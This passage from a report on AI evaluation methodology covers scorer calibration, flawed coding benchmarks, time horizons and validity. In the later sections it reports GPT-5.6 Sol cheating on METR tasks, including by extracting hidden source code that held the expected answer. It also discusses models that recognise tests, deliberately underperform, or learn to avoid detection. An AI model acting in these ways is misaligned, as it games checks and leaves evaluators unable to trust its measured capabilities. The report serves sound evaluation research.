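[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

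Here p is the observed rate on n test answers, q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ right answers, and q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ wrong answers. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00210, 0.00036 and 0.00042, and the divisor is 0.75². The standard error is 7.2 points, and the 95 per cent interval is 52.7 to 80.7 per cent (66.7 ± 14.0).

Most of the increase from the original 9.0 points comes from dividing by 0.75, which scales up the noise along with the score. Even if the team knew both rates exactly, the margin would be 12.0 points. Uncertainty about the rates adds the other 2.0. These figures ignore clusters, and with the earlier design effect of 2.2 for the test items, the margin would be 19.2 points. Lee and colleagues also recommend adding a few imaginary answers to each count to make the interval more reliable in small samples. This gives a margin of 14.7 points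 without clusters.

For this probe, the team would do better to have people mark the 100 held-out answers directly. That would take the same number of labels as calibrating the automated scorer, need no correction, and give a margin of about 9.2 points. The automated scorer becomes worthwhile when it can mark many more answers than people can. With 100 labels for calibration, the corrected score becomes more precise than human marking at about 445 test answers. With an unlimited number, the margin would fall to 7.3 points.

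A poor judge can't match human marking, however many answers it marks. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 0.85 to do so, even in the most favourable case, where the model's true accuracy is 50 per cent. They measured seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

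### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the evaluator marks a random sample of the model's own answers by hand, subtracts the scorer's marks from the human marks, and adds the average difference to the scorer's average on the remaining answers.

Suppose people label 100 further answers from the model and accept 66 of them, while the scorer accepts 72. The scorer is 6 points too generous on this sample, so its 70 per cent on the test items becomes 64 per cent. A refined version, PPI++, also chooses how much to rely on the scorer:

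estimate = human average on labelled answers + λ × (scorer's average on test answers − scorer's average on labelled answers)

If λ is 1, this is the basic method, and if λ is 0, the evaluator ignores the scorer. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance. With the error rates above and 100 answers in each group, λ is about 0.4 and the estimate is 65.2 per cent. The margin is 7.7 points, compared with 10.9 for the basic method and 9.2 for the human labels alone. When the scorer is nearly useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. With such a scorer, the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very noisy because it divides by a number close to zero.

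Prediction-powered inference works only if the labelled answers resemble the test answers, including in the proportion that are right. If the team applied the basic method to its set of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the scorer would accept 57.5 per cent of them on average and people would accept 50 per cent. Subtracting the 7.5-point difference from the test score would give 62.5 per cent, about four points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 66.7 per cent, because it estimates the two error rates separately and doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the correction when evaluators reuse a fixed set of labels. This advantage holds only if the scorer's error rates are the same for the new answers as for the old ones.

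### Why a shared calibration can reverse two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that calibrating a scorer once and using it for every model can put two models in the wrong order. A single calibration is tempting because labels are expensive.

Suppose the scorer accepts 60 per cent of a second model's answers in the fault-finding probe. This model's answers are terse and rarely give a line number, so the scorer rejects a quarter of the right ones, but it also accepts only 5 per cent of the wrong ones because few sound convincing. With this sensitivity of 0.75 and specificity of 0.95, the model's true accuracy is 78.6 per cent. If the team uses the first model's error rates instead, the corrected score is 53.3 per cent, and the team would report that the first model leads by 13.3 points when it trails by 11.9. Labelling more of the first model's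 answers would make the team more confident in this result without correcting it.

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the truth. A shared correction divides any difference in how the scorer treats two models by J, so the distortion is worst when the scorer is poor. Fiedler proposes checking J for each model and the difference in J between them. In the example, the values are 0.75 and 0.70, so the difference looks harmless even though the models are ranked in the wrong order. Fiedler warns that a small difference is necessary but not sufficient. Comparing the two models' sensitivity and specificity separately would have exposed the problem.

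Fiedler found a reversal in real data too. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where an answer key gives the true accuracies. Gemma's true lead in biology was 4.8 points. The table shows the lead each method estimated with each of two judges. A minus sign means Qwen appeared to be ahead.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
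|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction made an already wrong result much worse. The judges were poor at marking Gemma's answers, with J at 0.09 and 0.18, and better at Qwen's, with J at 0.38 and 0.53. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

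In mathematics, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. The differences in J were small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 or 5.7 points, depending on the judge. An evaluator who compares models should therefore label some answers from each, although this detailed analysis covered only two subjects and doesn't show how often reversals happen.

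The UK AI Security Institute checks its automated scorer for open-ended questions against experts, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or belongs to an unfamiliar family, experts typically mark 50 of its answers for each set of questions. The institute measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and typically gets 0.75 to 0.90. It also compares the average marks that the scorer and the experts give to each source of answers, because a scorer can agree well with experts overall and still be biased towards one model.

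Fifty labels are enough to detect a very inaccurate scorer, but too few for a precise correction. If a third of the answers are wrong, only about 17 labels can be used to estimate specificity, and an estimate of 0.80 from 17 answers has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

### When the scorer is a program

A scoring program applies whatever rule its author wrote, and that rule can be wrong, even though evaluators often trust programs because they score consistently. In SWE-bench Verified, a solution passes if it satisfies tests taken from the original software project. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that are just as good.

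OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test imported a function by a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that named the function differently failed. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour not specified in the description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

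The 59.4 per cent is a share of only the problems that o3 struggled with, so it is weak evidence about the rest. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, and the true figure could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside that group. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, the audit mostly looked for right solutions that the tests reject. Problems whose tests accept wrong solutions would tend to be among those it left out.

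Flawed tests can also reward memorisation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included information from the release notes of a later version of the software about a parameter that the tests required. A strict test therefore favours a model that has seen the solution over a capable model that hasn't.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and withdrew the recommendation within months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the 731), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Neither count covers faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent. An independent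 audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks are unsolvable.

The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks, which would be impossible if 30 per cent had no passable solution. Some "broken" tasks can therefore be passed, because their tests may accept an incomplete fix, or a model may guess or remember what a strict test requires. The engineers judged that tests that check too little were the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, while the figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1 per cent. SWE-bench Pro has errors in both directions, and the pass rate doesn't show which dominate.

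### Automated tests and human reviewers

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared automated tests with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), staff checked by hand whether an agent's code was good enough to add to a real project. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed the review.

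The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used outside reviewers. Four people who maintain three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

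METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68 per cent. If the reviewers accepted 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50. After the adjustment, scores from the automated tests were on average 24.2 points higher than scores from the reviewers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

Dividing by 68 per cent is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It treats the reviewers as a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that they never accept a bad change. If they accepted one bad change in ten, an observed 34 per cent would mean a true rate of 41 per cent instead of 50, and the tests would overstate performance by even more. The 68 per cent also has a margin of error of about 13 points, because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty.

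Some of the gap reflects different standards rather than test errors. Reviewers rejected some changes because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. A test that checks only whether code works is right to pass working code with poor style. A scorer's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the claim. Untidy code counts as a success if the claim is "the model can repair this fault", but not if it is "the model can produce changes that a project would accept".

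METR also warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and received no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems.

### Giving the score a scale

Calibration can also mean linking a score to a familiar scale, as a human baseline does. METR's time horizon uses human working time as the scale.

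METR has people with relevant skills attempt its tasks and uses the times of successful attempts to measure each task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The curve fits these figures exactly when b is 1 and h is one hour. This horizon is measured in the time people need, so the agent itself may take more or less than an hour.

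The horizon is accurate only if the human times are. If every task took people half as long as METR had recorded, the horizon would be 30 minutes instead of an hour, even though the agent had solved the same tasks. Few of the longest tasks have measured times, because each attempt can take a skilled person a day or more and may still fail, so METR has to estimate the rest. This matters more as agents improve, because the task length at which they succeed half the time moves into the range with the weakest human data.

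The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Checking every mark would not have revealed the error, because it was in the conversion from marks to hours. In a note that month, Alexander Barry of METR examined how different modelling choices affect the estimates.

### A model's own confidence

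People also call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the many answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should be correct. This is a property of the model under test, while scorer calibration corrects the marks and scale calibration gives the result a meaning. A model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still get most answers wrong, provided its stated confidence is correspondingly low.

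Probes that ask for probabilities often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each item, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all items, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose three models each find 70 of the 100 faults and give a confidence level for each answer. The first always gives 70 per cent and gets a Brier score of 0.21. The second gives 85 per cent on 80 items, of which it gets 68 right, and 10 per cent on the other 20, of which it gets 2 right. It is as well calibrated as the first, but its confidence levels better separate right answers from wrong ones, and it scores 0.12. The third always gives 95 per cent and scores about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 it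 would get by always giving 50 per cent.

A model can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If its chance of being right is p and its stated confidence is f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p.

The Brier score still depends on the scorer. If a model assigns 95 per cent probability to a right answer and the scorer marks it wrong, that item contributes a squared error of 0.90 instead of 0.0025. A model that is more accurate than its scorer can therefore look overconfident.

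### When the labellers are wrong

Every correction described here treats human labels as the truth, an assumption Lee and colleagues state. Critics reply that people make mistakes and will make more as models surpass the people who label their answers. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of changes that had already passed a real review. OpenAI's engineers and its agent-assisted researchers differed by 49 tasks on which ones were broken.

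When labellers mark right answers as wrong, the model's corrected score comes out too low. Suppose 5 of the 50 answers labelled wrong are actually right, but the explanations were too sophisticated for the labellers to recognise this. The scorer correctly accepts most of these five, and each acceptance counts as an error. Its specificity then appears to be about 0.73 instead of 0.80, and the corrected score falls from 66.7 to 63.0 per cent.

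The opposite happens when the scorer and the labellers accept the same plausible but wrong answers. The scorer's specificity might then appear to be 0.80 when it is really 0.70. In that case, the true accuracy would be 61.5 per cent, and the correction would have removed less than half of the error. Agreement between people and the scorer can't reveal this, and neither can agreement between several judges.

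Evaluators can reduce the problem by putting more work into each label. With a calibration set of 100 answers, several experts can discuss every doubtful case for an hour, which they couldn't do with thousands. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest having several experts mark the same answers, since disagreement points to either unclear marking criteria or a poor marker.

Another remedy is to create cases whose answers are known in advance. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a single-author preprint on AI code review, Kwon (2026) reports that hand-scoring had counted claims in four runs whose answers were empty. Kwon rebuilt the scorer and tested it on a mix of 12 fabricated and 12 real claims. It rejected all the fabricated claims and kept 11 of the real ones. The sample was small, so Kwon puts the lower bound on the rejection rate for fabricated claims at 75 per cent.

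The same approach helps with the fault-finding probe. The team planted each fault, so it already knows the right line, and a labeller only has to decide whether the model's answer refers to that line. This is easy even if the model is far better than the labeller at finding faults. Some tasks, such as judging a research plan that no available expert fully understands, have no known answer to check against. For these tasks, an evaluator can report how often people and the scorer agree but can't calculate the scorer's accuracy from that.

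## The view that validity comes before precision

On this view, evaluators should settle what a score means before they work on making it precise. A perfectly calibrated scorer would let the team know exactly how many planted faults the model found, but not whether it can find the mistakes programmers make at work, which is probably what readers of the score care about.

Suppose the model finds 70 per cent of planted faults but only 45 per cent of real ones. One team tests it on 10,000 planted faults and gets 70 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Another team collects 40 real faults from the records of software projects. The model finds 18 of them, or 45 per cent, with a margin of 15.4 points. The first interval is 17 times narrower than the second, but its lower end is 24 points above the true rate for real faults. A company that required at least 65 per cent would approve the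 model on the first result and reject it on the second.

Statisticians combine the two sources of error by adding the square of the bias to the variance. The square root of the total is the typical error, which is 25 points for the large test and 7.9 for the small one. When accuracy is near 50 per cent, the average over n unbiased items has a variance of about 0.25/n, so a bias of b adds as much to the total as the sampling error of a test with 0.25/b² items. A million items with a 10-point bias (b = 0.1) are therefore about as useful as 25 unbiased items. Readers are also more likely to question a result with a wide interval than one with a narrow interval in the wrong place.

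### Construct, internal and external validity

Construct validity is the match between a probe and the capability it is meant to measure. This match fails if the model spots planted faults by their style. Internal validity is how far the score reflects the model's performance on the task rather than a flaw in the test. A probe whose file names contain the answers lacks internal validity. External validity is how far the result holds under other conditions, such as ordinary use.

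The fault-finding probe has a problem with external validity even if its faults are realistic. Every program in it contains exactly one fault, but most programs a reviewer sees at work contain none. Suppose 1 program in 20 is faulty, and the model finds the fault in 70 per cent of faulty programs but also reports a fault in 20 per cent of sound ones. In 1,000 programs, it would find 35 of the 50 real faults and raise 190 false alarms, so only 16 per cent of its reports would be right. The probe can't measure the rate of false alarms because it contains no sound programs.

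The EU has made part of this a formal requirement. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It does not list construct validity separately, although showing that a result held for real code would provide much of the evidence for it. Reproducibility is the weakest of the three requirements, because even a test with the answers in its file names would give the same result every time.

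### A review of 445 benchmarks

The most thorough evidence on how well published tests meet these standards comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check reduced these to 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

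About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. So only about 41 per cent of all papers gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 35 per cent compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects, and 32 per cent included a human baseline. Bean and colleagues conclude that nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

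The choice of benchmark items also affects the confidence intervals. About 12 per cent of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27 per cent took some. Only 17 per cent used any random sampling, although the usual interval assumes that the items are a random sample. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with the AIME mathematics competition, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on AIME problems would not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

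Automated marking can also distort what a benchmark measures. About 81 per cent of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, which works only if the right answer has a fixed form. The Network warns that automating marking can lead evaluators to test what a machine can easily score rather than what they wanted to know.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing the incidental skills separately. The fault-finding team could point to a line and ask the model for its line number. If the model often gave the wrong number, then in some of its failures on the probe it would have found the fault but misreported the line. The team could also sort the wrong answers on the probe by cause. If most came from misunderstanding the code, that would support the claim that the probe measures code reading.

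They also apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. But solving the problems takes reading comprehension and calculation as well as reasoning, so they want more evidence before anyone treats a score as a measure of logical reasoning.

Researchers at Princeton University argue in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that average accuracy may be the wrong quantity to measure, even for a well-defined capability. Suppose two models each score 70 per cent on a 100-item test. The first always gets the same 70 items right, while the second has a 70 per cent chance on every item. Over five runs, the first would succeed every time on 70 items and the second on only about 17. A user could learn which tasks the first model fails and avoid using it for them, but could not predict the second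 model's failures. A narrower confidence interval around 70 per cent would not show this difference.

The Princeton researchers ran 14 leading models more than 500 times in total and measured consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, ability to predict failure, and the severity of failures. They found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. They call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

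### Whether losses of validity multiply

A pipeline can lose validity at several stages. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper from August, proposes that these losses multiply in tests of AI agents:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ describes how closely the tasks match the capability, V₂ how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ how well the scorer agrees with an independent reference. Each runs from 0 to 1. If all three are 0.8, the limit is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Caban advises against basing important decisions on a score without further validation if the limit is 0.50 or lower, so three fairly good values of 0.8 would barely pass.

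The arithmetic is easiest to check if each V is the share of items that are sound at that stage. Suppose 80 of 100 items are sound at each of the three stages. If faults at different stages are independent, about 51 items are sound at all three. If the same 20 items are faulty at every stage, 80 are. If a different 20 are faulty at each stage, only 40 are. Multiplying the three values therefore gives the right share when faults are independent, but otherwise the true share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

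The same item may well fail at several stages. A vaguely worded task, for example, is likely to test the capability poorly, confuse the simulated user and be hard to mark. Multiplying the pass rates would still work if the evaluator measured each stage only on the items that had passed the earlier ones. If the same 20 items fail at every stage, this gives 0.8 × 1 × 1.

Caban expects dependence to make the calculated limit too high, because if one company's models write the tasks, simulate the users and mark the results, they may share biases that estimates from other pipelines miss. That is plausible, but the example above shows that the product can also be too low, in which case it isn't an upper limit. Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a proved result. The three measures are also on different scales (V₁ is one minus a distance between distributions, V₂ a correlation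 and V₃ an agreement coefficient), so their product can't be read as a proportion.

Caban applied the model to five configurations of four agent benchmarks and could not calculate a total for any of them. Three of the benchmarks use a fixed rule as the scorer, so there is no second rater to compare it with, and nobody has published the comparison with people that the fourth needs. Some of the other inputs are also doubtful. Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks because a program that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, but that program passed only 6 per cent of the retail tasks, so the same method would give 0.94. Caban is right that several moderate losses can amount to a large one, but evaluators shouldn't publish a figure such as 0.51 as if they had measured it.

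### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Two cases from 2026 show how much a decision about what a measurement means can change the result. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

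METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the first interval is eight times its lower end. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't bring the estimates closer together, because the scoring rules measure different things. If cheating counts as success, the horizon describes what the model can achieve by any means, including exploiting bugs that may exist only in METR's test environment. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon a combination of ability and willingness to follow the rules, so a model that takes a shortcut gets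 no credit even if it could have done the work honestly.

Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which they aren't if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't otherwise do. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

If METR caught every attempt to cheat, the horizon for honest work should lie between the first and last estimates, a range too wide to be useful. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer rules may therefore reduce cheating, but evaluators still have to decide in advance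 how to count violations.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The second case concerns the protocol. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The first comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

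| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 35.9 points when both are at the maximum. The choice of items can't explain it, because both harnesses used the same semi-private set. Reasoning effort also appears to matter more in the Standard harness, where scores range over 45 points, than in the adapter, where they range over about 3. However, the adapter's scores are so close to 100 that they have little room to differ.

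Reporters soon compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. Astra was far ahead either way, but the faulty comparison credited the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

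OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

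### One protocol for every model or the best for each

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because its models are trained with those settings and customers use them that way. If a protocol deletes the model's reasoning, a low score may show only that the model needs its memory. Mistaking that for a lack of ability could be serious in safety decisions, because evaluators can't rule out a dangerous capability with a protocol that handicaps the model.

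ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a minimal interface that gives every company's models the same conditions. It also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Developers who choose their own settings have an obvious interest in the result, and their scores can be impossible to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* examines a table of SWE-bench Verified scores in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and finds that only two scores, both for Anthropic models, are comparable with each other, because the developers had used different tools and numbers of attempts, among other things.

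Neither side's protocol is neutral. A single interface favours models that suit it, and custom settings favour developers with more time and money. The Network's rule resolves part of the dispute by keeping scoring comparable while letting prompts and settings differ. The scoring rule has to be the same for every model. If METR, for example, counted cheating as failure for one model and success for another, comparing their horizons would be meaningless.

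On this approach, an evaluator should use one protocol to compare models under identical conditions, but adapt the protocol to a particular model to find out what it can do. Comparing the best that several models can do is harder. A fair approach might be to give each model the same elicitation budget and tuning items, then score them all by the same rule. Astra's adapter result alone can't support such a comparison, because other models would need equally suitable settings.

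Comparisons with people depend on the protocol too. In another harness, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code. It warns that those results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize now plans to report both Standard and Provider Adapter results on its leaderboard, clearly labeled. This seems right when an evaluator can run both, since the gap between them shows how much the result depends on memory management.

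### When a model recognises a test

A protocol whose settings all match everyday use can still fail to predict everyday behaviour if the model detects cues that it is being tested. The Network treats this as a threat to external validity, because real use rarely contains those cues. For example, a short program with numbered lines and exactly one fault looks much more like an exam question than a colleague's code.

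A model that recognises a test might try harder than usual, look for weaknesses in the scorer or deliberately do badly. If the evaluator has ruled out cheating and leaked answers, a high score still shows that the model can do the task, even if it tried harder than usual. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, since the model may have held back. Recognition is therefore a bigger problem for evaluators trying to show that a dangerous capability is absent than for those trying to show that a useful one is present.

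Tests of behaviour are even more vulnerable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases in a new test, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. A model could produce that result by learning to stay within its limits or by learning to recognise this kind of test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and says that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

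More items of the same kind don't help, because they all contain the same cues. The fault-finding team could present the same faults both as test questions and as part of an ordinary request to review a project. A difference in scores would show that presentation matters, though the cause might be the extra code rather than recognition of the test. No difference would be reassuring only if the second version looked like ordinary work to the model. The Network advises evaluators to report any case where a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

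### The statistical reply

Supporters of confidence intervals can accept all this and still object that validity is often a matter of opinion, which makes a rule that puts it first hard to apply. In the review by Bean and colleagues, two experts independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Caban found a similar problem in a survey of 55 papers, rated by Caban and three language models. The raters agreed well (0.83) on which agreement statistic a paper reported, but much less (0.54) on whether its use was sound.

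The remedy is to measure validity, and social scientists have long had methods for this. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. A probe has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same capability, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate strongly with scores on tests of different capabilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 benchmarks. A probe has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, such as how many faults a model finds in real projects.

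Each of these checks produces an estimate that needs its own interval. Suppose the team tests ten models and finds a correlation of 0.8 between probe scores and success in real code review. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95. If the probe's correlation with a general knowledge test is 0.7, that interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92. With ten models, the team can't tell whether the probe measures fault-finding or general ability, especially since newer and larger models tend to do better on almost every test.

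The same applies to the claim that planted faults are easier than real ones. If the model finds 70 of 100 planted faults and 18 of 40 real ones, the difference is 25 points with a margin of 17.8, before correcting for clusters. That is reasonable evidence of a validity problem. If the model had instead found 5 of only 10 real faults, the difference would be 20 points with a margin of about 32, and the planted faults might still be good substitutes for real ones.

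The two cases from 2026 support this reply as much as they support the case for validity. METR found out how much its treatment of cheating mattered by calculating the horizon under each rule, and ARC Prize found out how much the harness mattered by running both. Bean and colleagues also treat validity and statistics as compatible. One of their eight recommendations is that benchmark papers should report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models. A confidence interval means little unless the evaluator has chosen the right quantity to measure, but the evaluator usually needs data and intervals to show that the choice was right.

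## How to divide a limited number of items and a limited budget

Evidence of validity takes items and money, and so does almost everything else that the five views require. In the fault-finding probe, the team can't use a program in the final test if it has used that program for tuning. The people who label 100 answers to calibrate the scorer could have marked held-out answers instead. The description-only control takes as many model runs as the main test, and someone has to find and check any real faults. Human judgement can be the most expensive of these. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives the example of $5 per judgement, or $50,000 for each round of a large evaluation.

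### One calculation for items and labels

Corrected for clusters and the scorer's errors, the probe's score is 66.7 per cent, plus or minus 19.2 points. The team can calculate each part of the variance separately to see where that margin comes from.

1. The choice of items contributes 0.7 × 0.3/100, or 0.0021. The design effect of 2.2 raises this to 0.00462.
2. Uncertainty about the scorer's specificity contributes 0.00036 and uncertainty about its sensitivity 0.00042, so the labels contribute 0.00078 together.
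3. The total is 0.00540. The scorer correction divides it by 0.75², which gives 0.00960.
4. The square root is 9.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 19.2.

The items account for 86 per cent of the variance and the labels for 14 per cent. If the team adds 100 items from 20 new programs, the variance from the items halves to 0.00231 and the margin falls to 14.5 points. If it doubles the labels instead, the variance from the labels halves to 0.00039 and the margin falls only to 18.5 points.

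| Change to the probe | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| None | 19.2 points |
| 100 more items, from 20 new programs | 14.5 |
| 100 more items, from the same 20 programs | 17.8 |
| 100 more labels | 18.5 |
| Unlimited labels | 17.8 |
| Better marking criteria that raise specificity from 0.80 to 0.95 | 16.2 |
| People mark the 100 held-out answers and the team drops the scorer | 13.7 |

The design in the last row uses the same number of labels as the original and does better than even the 20 new programs. It works because the test is small enough for people to mark in full. With thousands of answers, the team would need the scorer again.

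The team could also get the 20 extra programs by moving 20 of its 59 tuning programs to the held-out set before tuning starts. It would then compare prompts on 195 items instead of 295, which would widen the margin of error of those comparisons by about 23 per cent. That seems a good trade here, especially since the published claim has to rest on the final score rather than on the choice of prompt.

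### When labels are the better purchase

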